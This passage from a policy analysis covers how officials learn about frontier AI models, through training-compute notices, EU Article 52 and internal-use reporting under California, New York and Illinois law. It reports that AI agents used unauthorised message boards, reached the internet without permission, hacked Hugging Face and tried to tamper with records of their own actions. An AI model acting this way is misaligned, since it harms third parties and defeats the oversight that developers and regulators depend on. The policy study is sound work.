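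The wiki case also affects how much we can infer from the good examples. Outsiders know about the incidents that companies disclosed and a few concealed ones that were leaked or that outside researchers found, but they can't count the rest. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was only partly voluntary, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A company that invites scrutiny can also limit it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week of events, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

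Liability is a stronger alternative to regulation than relying on companies' goodwill. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when the threat of a lawsuit controls risk better than rules do. Liability works better when a company knows far more about the danger than a regulator could, as is true of frontier AI. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, or when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit. Anthropic's victims, for example, could not have sued over intrusions they had not noticed. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, and the fear of one gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence.

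Existing disclosure law leaves the same gap. In the United States, listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks, according to a September explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may fall under none of these rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, calls for reporting as well as liability.

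Officials can also test models themselves. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, did so covertly in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got usable help with planning an attack from each platform in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Anyone can sign up for those products, but an agency needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. The UK AI Security Institute has such access. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

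US officials have wide access of this kind, but they can lose it. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, wants access to every model under a voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director would not say which companies take part. Two months earlier, parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between the government and Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The president's order of 2 June, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, envisages access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. A company that never plans to share a model has no sharing date to count back from.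 Officials could therefore have remained unaware of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face even if its developer had fully complied with the order.

The second premise is therefore mostly sound for models that stay inside American companies. Officials do learn some things about these models, but only when a company chooses to tell them, a reporter has a source, or a victim notices something wrong.

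### Whether earlier knowledge would change anything

OpenAI knew early about the trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach, but this did not help much. The first agent left a message for others on 12 May. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The people running the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as an account of several missed warnings. If engineers with the full logs did not see what was coming, an official with a two-page notice would probably have missed it too.

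An official can warn everyone else, which a developer might not do. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, on 23 July, and Anthropic found signs of intrusions the same day. Some of the intrusions dated from April, so a similar warning in late May might have led Anthropic to those victims about eight weeks sooner. A confidential notice to an authority would have had this effect only if the authority had understood it and passed on the substance.

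The clearest example of officials acting on early information concerns encryption. On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that leading AI companies had told it about recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agency urged organisations to move to newer standards designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Days before, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Anthropic said nobody could yet use its findings in practice, and the government saw no immediate and widespread threat.

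In this case, companies told officials about research results, and the officials gave the country more urgent advice because of them. That gives the third premise limited support, since American and British officials had already set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031 and the news only added urgency to that policy. The case also weakens the second premise, because the companies came forward although no general law required them to. But they had good reason to, since their own products rely on encryption. A company would have much less reason to volunteer that its agents had attacked a third party.

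California shows that a notice may not change what a developer does. A single adviser reads the confidential summaries that developers send the state. Transformer points out that the adviser can alert the attorney general, but even the governor cannot compel a company to change its plans. The federal government has more power but is currently less willing to use it. In his June order, Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

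Congress may change that. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access before release, and would generally allow deployment only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Either bill would let officials act on what they learned, although Gottheimer's review would still begin only when a company wanted to deploy.

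Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A short notice is a small burden for a large developer, so anyone who expects officials to respond as the NSA did in December should readily accept the requirement, but there is no reason to want it if officials are expected to file the notice and wait. The evidence so far is one encouraging case and several discouraging ones, which mostly reflect weak powers and small staffs that legislators can change.

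### What the notices would cost

Notices could overwhelm small agencies. The economist Előd Takáts described how this happens in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a study of the reports that banks file on possible money laundering. A bank that fears a fine for staying silent will report almost anything, and investigators then struggle to find the reports that matter. A badly drafted AI rule could have the same effect. CNA described a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. At least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions. The dataset has roughly 1,300 transcripts, so a statute that counted each agent separately would produce about 260 notices from one week of one company's tests.

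Lawmakers can limit the number of notices by choosing a narrower trigger and covering fewer companies. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If ten such companies each put a dozen new models into internal use in a year, an agency would get 120 notices, or between two and three a week. Incident reports would be harder to limit in advance, because nobody knows how many incidents there will be.

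Quick notices are also more likely to contain errors. Anthropic attributed its mistaken July account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. A short deadline will produce more accounts like it, and an official who acts on one may act wrongly. Other fields usually handle this by requiring a brief early notice and a later correction if needed, which is in effect what Anthropic did without a law.

Companies object more strongly to publishing what they know. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. Developers had also fought a version of California's SB 53 that would have made their reports on internal use public, and lawmakers dropped the requirement. These objections are much weaker against a confidential notice that gives the date internal use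 began and the results of a few tests. An agency that holds many companies' secrets is still an attractive target for spies, so it needs good safeguards.

The best free-speech precedent for opponents of a notice requirement is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to express views on contested subjects. A developer could make a similar argument against a statute that requires it to describe its own model as a catastrophic risk. A duty to report facts, such as the size of a training run or an agent's entry into another company's network, would be easier to defend than a duty to report the developer's own assessment of danger.

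The hardest objection to answer is that a government may abuse early knowledge. An intelligence agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may prefer to keep it secret and use it. An administration could also use what it learns to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously after its dispute with the White House over military uses of its models. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only through a court, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

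Secrecy is also politically dangerous, because it leaves the company as the only party that knows what its model can do. Stix and colleagues warned that power could build up unnoticed inside AI companies. Who receives a notice matters more here than whether one is required. A notice to a civilian agency, with a copy to a legislative committee, is harder for one office to suppress or exploit than a private briefing. It also gives the state facts about a model rather than the model itself, which is less than the NSA already receives from companies that volunteer.

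## Requiring notice of training runs

A developer can tell an authority about a model before the model exists. Frontier training occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips must be reserved, so the company knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. Legislators can therefore set a computation threshold and require companies to report any run they plan or carry out above it.

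Officials learn from such a notice that a model is coming, who is building it and how big the training run is. The rule can also require dates and a location. If every company complied, officials would have a list of the runs that had been started, which today's estimates of the disclosure lag lack. They could also ask to test a model before the developer's staff came to rely on it. They would learn little about the model's capabilities, because the developer can only forecast them at that stage.

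### How to count a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The EU requires notice above 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The American threshold, which is no longer in force, was ten times higher.

Engineers use a rule of thumb for language models:

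C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (or weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads during training. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token.

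For a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost five times the EU threshold and just under half the American one.

The other method is to calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach in practice. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% of their peak do about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. A cluster of that size would take about 3 days to pass 10^25 FLOP, 14 days to finish the 4.8 × 10^25 run and 29 days to pass 10^26.

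These estimates are rough, and the Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used slightly less. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that compute is harder to estimate for complex model designs and that the field needs standard methods.

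The total also depends on which operations count. The Commission wants developers to include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation behind all 100. It may leave out safety tests, and failed experiments that taught its staff something but added nothing to the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a simpler count that covers only the large pre-training run, because the known relationship between compute and performance applies to that stage. Rules also need to define a single operation. The American proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without such a convention, one company could report twice as many operations as another for the same run.

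### The American duty and its end

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

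Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attack, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The owner of a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and processing power. Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

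On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed a permanent system. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), each covered company would email the department on the 15th of January, April, July and October with a list of the runs above 10^26 that it was conducting or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions on the same subjects as the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company that no longer had runs to report would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

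Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The rule never took effect, so the estimate is untested, but it suggests that paperwork is a minor objection to notices of this kind.

The proposal's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to prepare for national defence. Commerce therefore wanted to know whether it should stimulate the development of models that military suppliers would need, as well as which models were dangerous or badly protected. Officials who collect notices for both reasons may find it awkward to act against a model they want the country to have.

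Requiring companies to report their plans six months ahead works only if they have made those plans by the filing date. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run would not have had to report it until 15 July. In those 90 days, the cluster described above can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run three times the threshold could finish before the department heard of it. Detailed answers would take up to another month. Commerce could have fixed this by requiring a short extra notice whenever plans changed between filings.

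Such faults never had time to appear. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two months earlier, the Commerce rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out.

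Trump's June 2026 order, number 14409, does not restore the duty. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes Washington's change of mood partly to Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but the order relies on companies to cooperate. It encourages them to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because that period is tied to release, it gives officials no warning of a training run.

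### Article 52 of the EU's AI Act

The European duty is in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission when a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must give notice without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the provider learning that it will.

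The second half of that deadline makes notice possible before training ends. Companies allocate their chips before a run starts, so in its guidelines the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute beforehand and to notify it if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking compute in case the run grows, and they must include post-training in the total. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

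The notice can be very short. The guidelines call for the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the company arrived at it. If the duty applied to Mythos Preview, a complete, on-time notice could have left out the hacking abilities that later alarmed governments. In effect, the notice registers a model whose provider must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

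A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in this class can dispute the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, for instance with benchmark results or, before training ends, with forecasts of them. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

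A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as equally capable, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must publish an up-to-date list of the models in this class while protecting trade secrets, which gives the public a small share of the information.

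The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers already training or planning such a model for the EU market had two weeks to notify. For its first year the duty relied largely on cooperation, because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they did not yet fully comply with it.

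Two features of the law limit what officials learn. The Commission applies the notification duty to models meant for the EU market, so it is uncertain whether the duty covers a purely internal model. The Commission also treats a model as the same model whatever its developer later does to it. If a developer notifies the Commission of a model and then spends a year using reinforcement learning to make it far better at hacking, Article 52 does not appear to require another notice. The developer must keep assessing the risks, but officials may not be prompted to look again. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model, a third is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

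### Before the run, during it or at the end

Legislators can require notice before a run starts, when it reaches a threshold, or when it ends. The table uses the example of a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the cluster of 100,000 chips, which takes about 58 days.

| When notice arrives | Day | Share of the run complete | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0 or earlier | None | Plans and forecasts |
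| On passing 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 5% | The same, and early prediction error |
| Two weeks after that | 17 | 29% | First tests of checkpoints |
| On passing 10^26 FLOP | 29 | 50% | More tests, better forecasts |
| On completion | 58 | 100% | Tests of the full pre-trained model |

If a developer notifies regulators two weeks after a run crosses the EU compute threshold, the run will already have used about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. A shorter run can finish before the notice arrives, as in the earlier example, where training ends on day 14, three days before the notice would come.

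The Commission's demand for an estimate before training avoids most of this problem. But a company that makes its estimate the day before the run begins can claim it has two weeks from then to give notice. That makes the notice due on day 13, when the example run is 94% complete. The words "without delay" are meant to prevent this, but an official would have to prove that the company could have given notice sooner. Requiring notice a fixed number of days before the run starts would be simpler.

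Companies postpone training runs, change their size or abandon them, so some notices given this early will describe models that never appear. Early notices will also contain more intentions than facts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that a company could include the expected dates, compute and capability level, a description of the training data, the location of the cluster, and how staff will watch for dangerous capabilities during training. These details would help officials decide which models to examine, but a company could describe the expected capability vaguely and nobody could show that it was wrong.

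Requiring notice only when a run is complete has two advantages: the notice can include real test results, and officials do not have to process notices about abandoned runs. But a model can be stolen or used internally before the run is complete. It is probably best to require a brief notice before the run and an update when pre-training ends. The early notice gives an agency time to reserve testers and computing time, and the agency can use the update to judge whether the model warrants them. Article 52 gives the Commission something close to the early notice but does not provide for the update.

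### Why compute predicts capability only roughly

Legislators chose compute because larger training runs had for years produced better models, though the relationship was never exact. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows a particular danger in models above 10^26 FLOP. They examine SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied safety-plan requirements and legal liability above that threshold. Its supporters intended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

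Shortly after the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, rather than building the much bigger model many people had expected. In mathematics and coding, o1 outperformed the other leading models by a wide margin. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full o1.

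Models like these give better answers when they have more time to think, so part of their capability comes from inference-time compute, the computation they use while answering. A threshold for training compute doesn't count it, so a developer can improve a model's answers a good deal without getting any closer to having to report. Even 100,000 tokens of reasoning take only 8 × 10^16 operations for a model with 400 billion active parameters, at about 8 × 10^11 per token, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold.

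Reinforcement learning has also raised the share of training compute used in post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that this share was once about 1%, and that by mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20% and rising. Under a rule that counts only pre-training, a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in that stage would fall below the EU threshold, even if post-training made up a fifth of the total and brought it to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission's broader count includes post-training, but it gives operations in both stages equal weight, although those in post-training may add much more capability. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

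Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, opens a wider gap because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the tokens adds 8 × 10^23, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. That is about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the small model learned from one whose training used almost five times the threshold.

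As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold lets developers train increasingly capable models without giving notice. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, in three. The rate here is only an illustration, but any steady improvement has the same effect.

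Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because models well behind the frontier start to cross the threshold. On H100 chips at 40% of their peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. Critics of SB 1047 made this complaint, and its sponsors responded by limiting the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Commission can adjust its threshold as technology changes, but frequent changes require considerable technical skill from an agency, and companies need to know in advance which rule will apply to their next run.

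Some questions about how to count training have no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. They also ask how to treat models that keep learning while customers use them, since their training has no clear end. In a third example, a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, which the company uses to train a successor that falls below the threshold. Legislators can choose an answer to each question, but the more the answer matters to a company, the more reason it has to arrange its training around the definition.

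### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes it as a way to find models of potential concern, which officials can then examine by other methods. On this view, a threshold works like an income level above which a tax office examines returns more closely. The office will check many people who paid correctly and miss some who did not, but it needs some way to choose which returns to look at first.

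Compute is also the only candidate trigger that a company knows before training begins. Test results come too late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law that applies once a developer finds a dangerous capability gives developers a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold gives them no such reason, since a company that wants a very large model has to use the compute whether or not it tests the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan, though critics, also concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of the model.

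How much the threshold's errors matter depends on what the law requires of developers whose training runs cross it. A false alarm can delay a harmless product by months under an approval rule, but a notification rule only requires a short form, so legislators can set the threshold low and accept the false alarms. Much of the criticism of SB 1047 concerned a bill that imposed heavier duties than notification, so it applies less strongly to a notification rule.

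Missed models are a more serious problem, although many come from companies that officials would already know. OpenAI built o1-mini alongside larger models, and a developer that distils its own best model has to train that model first. If the larger run leads to a notice, officials can ask what else the company is making. They will still miss a small company that trains on the answers of another developer's model, because that developer's notice won't mention the small company. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is useful in that case, but only once officials have heard of the model.

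### Covering companies by size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office, and they state in it that the views are their own.

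They compare AI with banking. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed, so American law places many duties on the bank itself and varies them with its size. AI developers change their models and methods constantly, while the list of companies that can afford to compete at the frontier changes much more slowly.

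Supervising the whole company also lets officials ask about dangers that notices based on each model's compute would miss. A developer might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, together on a task and get results that none could achieve alone. It might also combine a capable general model with a weaker one that contains dangerous biological knowledge.

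A spending test also has weaknesses. Companies may dispute what counts as AI research. They may also divide it among affiliates, so the law has to treat related companies as one. A developer that built capable models on a small budget would not have to report. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company with a research budget of $900 million could in principle pay for six in a year and remain below Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit. A spending test also determines who must report but not when. New York's registration of developers has the same weakness because, as Kwon and Casper observe, it identifies the developers but not their internal systems.

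A notification rule therefore needs to specify which event triggers notice, as well as which companies it covers. The framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill combines a test of model size with a financial test, which would exempt small companies. The exemption would apply even to a small company with an exceptionally large training run, whose model could be as dangerous as any other company's.

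Legislators could avoid that by treating the two tests as alternatives. A company above the spending limit would report every major training run, however little compute it used, and any other company would report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers would gain nothing by keeping a run just under 10^26. Arguments about what to count would remain for smaller companies with runs close to that threshold. The law would also have to define a "major" run for the large companies, perhaps as any run that the company expects to produce a model at least as capable as its best existing one.

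## Requiring notice of internal use

Notice of a training run lets officials know that a model is coming, but not when the developer's staff start using it. They may start before training ends, as they did with Mythos Preview, or months afterwards. A rule on internal use would require the developer to report the date its staff start using a model. Three American states have passed laws that deal with internal use, but none requires exactly this, partly because the date is hard to define.

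### When testing becomes use

Developers run every model for a time only to find out what it can do, and nobody wants a notice each time an engineer tries a new checkpoint. Kwon and Casper explain that it is hard to say when this period ends, because a system that speeds up a company's research does useful work while also giving the company data for improving it. A narrow exemption for testing would burden ordinary research, while a broad one would let a company describe almost any use as a test.

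A simple definition might be that internal use begins when staff rely on a model's output for something other than training or evaluating that model. This definition works well in easy cases but poorly in some important ones.

Under the definition, ten researchers testing a new model for a month does not count as use. That is sensible if they only ask the model questions, but a few researchers can run hundreds of agents at once, so the number of people is a poor measure of activity. The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident so far, came from about 700 agents during what the definition treats as testing. Legislators could count a test as use when the model has access to real systems, but that would not have covered the attack either, because OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. No definition of use will cover every dangerous test, which is one reason to require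 incident reports as well.

A model that writes most of a company's code is clearly in use, but it is hard to say when that use began. Transformer reports that Anthropic put the share of its internal code written by Claude at over 80% in June 2026. A share like that grows over months, as a few engineers try the model on small jobs and others copy them. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may go from experiment to daily reliance without a moment that clearly counts as deployment. The law can set a starting date by choosing an event that computers already record, such as the first day anyone outside the model's development team can log in to it.

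A third difficulty arises when a developer fine-tunes a model every day, for instance on the company's own code. If each day's version counts as a new model, the developer must file 365 notices a year. If none does, a single notice covers a model that may soon be much more capable than the one described in it. The usual compromise is to require a new notice after a "material" change, but the company then decides what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February. By March the system may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to report.

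The law should require developers to compare each new version of a model with the last one they reported. Suppose a developer must report any improvement of 5% on a set of tests, and its model improves by 0.5% a day. If the developer compares each version with the previous day's, it never has to report, although the model is 57% better after 90 days. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it must report on day 10. The law also has to cover copies, because a company can adapt one assessed model for several jobs and then change each copy separately.

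Developers may also need to give notice when they use a released model internally, because staff may run a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI's staff did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A law that covers only models unavailable to outsiders would miss such versions, so the definition should cover any version with its own safeguards and permissions, even if the company sells another version.

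With these changes, the rule might count internal use as starting on the first day that either someone outside the development team can use a version of the model for their work or that version can change systems the company relies on. The developer would report again once the version's capabilities or its access to systems had grown by a set amount since the last notice.

### What three American states require

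The laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording. California's is the oldest, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties on internal use fall on large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

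A large developer must publish and follow a document called a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also describes how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

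The law does not define "extensively". According to Kwon and Casper, it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how much they rely on its output. If 200 engineers use a new model for a week, their employer can plausibly say this use is not yet extensive.

Kwon and Casper treat the phrase as the threshold at which duties on internal use begin, but the statute also supports a narrower reading. "Extensively" appears only in the list of things the framework must describe. The duty to send the state confidential summaries has no such limit and covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". On this reading, a developer cannot withhold a summary because only a few people have used the model. But the duty depends on the company having made an assessment, so a company that hasn't made one may have nothing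 to send.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a rule like this requires a company to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. The framework limits this to some extent, since a developer must carry out any assessment it has promised, but the developer decides what to promise. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that nothing in the laws requires a company's safety practices to meet a minimum standard of quality.

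New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The texts of the two laws are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws differ from California's mainly in their deadlines and in how much choice they leave the developer.

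| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Already in force | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework duty from January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, with a role for the agency in agreeing it |
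| Ordinary incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

In California, a developer can set its own schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The schedule must be reasonable, but officials who object would have to dispute it after the developer has set it. New York avoids such disputes by requiring its office to agree to the schedule in advance.

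New York and Illinois also start the reporting period for incidents at a better point. California's 15 days run from when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, so a company can argue that it had discovered only some odd behaviour and was still investigating. Under the other two laws, the period can start once the company has facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that an incident has occurred, even if the company has not yet reached that conclusion.

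New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It might not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in San Francisco, but it probably would if even one team in a New York office used the model.

All three laws also let a developer share a model with outsiders for development or evaluation without counting this as deployment, and Illinois also exempts sharing for research. This is sensible, since a company should be able to invite testers without first publishing a report. But a partner could work with an unreleased model for months under the same exemption, and it would be hard to establish from outside whether the partner was mainly evaluating the model or mainly benefiting from it.

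### How long a quarterly report can take

None of the three laws requires developers to notify officials when they start using a model internally. Officials learn of it from the next summary, if the developer has assessed the model by then. Under a three-month schedule, the wait is longest, about 90 days, when a company starts using a model the day after it reports. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months (122 days), it grows over those 90 days by a factor of 2^(90/122), or about 1.7, for example from tasks that take a skilled person ten hours to tasks that take nearly seventeen.

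If models go into use on random days, the average wait is half as long, about 45 days, and the factor is 1.3. But a company that wanted to delay notice could start using a model the day after a filing. The table gives the longest wait under several schedules.

| Report due | Longest wait in days | Time horizon multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | 3 | 1.02 |
| Within 15 days | 15 | 1.1 |
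| Every three months | 90 | 1.7 |
| Every six months | 182 | 2.8 |
| Every year | 365 | 8 |

For example, if Anthropic had sent California a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff began using Mythos Preview, the next one would have been due on 23 May. Anthropic publicly announced the model on 7 April, so the confidential report to officials could have arrived more than six weeks later.

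Arnold and Llerena note that evaluation organisations such as METR favour periodic reports, because they save time and because a developer that must finish an assessment before a launch has a reason to rush it. This argument is persuasive for a detailed assessment, which takes weeks and benefits from experience of the model in use. It applies much less to the date use began, which the company knows at once and can report in a single line. A law could require the date within a few days and leave the assessment for the quarterly summary.

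### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have counted

Quarterly reports would be less important if officials heard quickly about anything that went badly wrong. The state laws do require incident reports, but they define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that the July attack on Hugging Face may not have been one. All three laws use the same four categories:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
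2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
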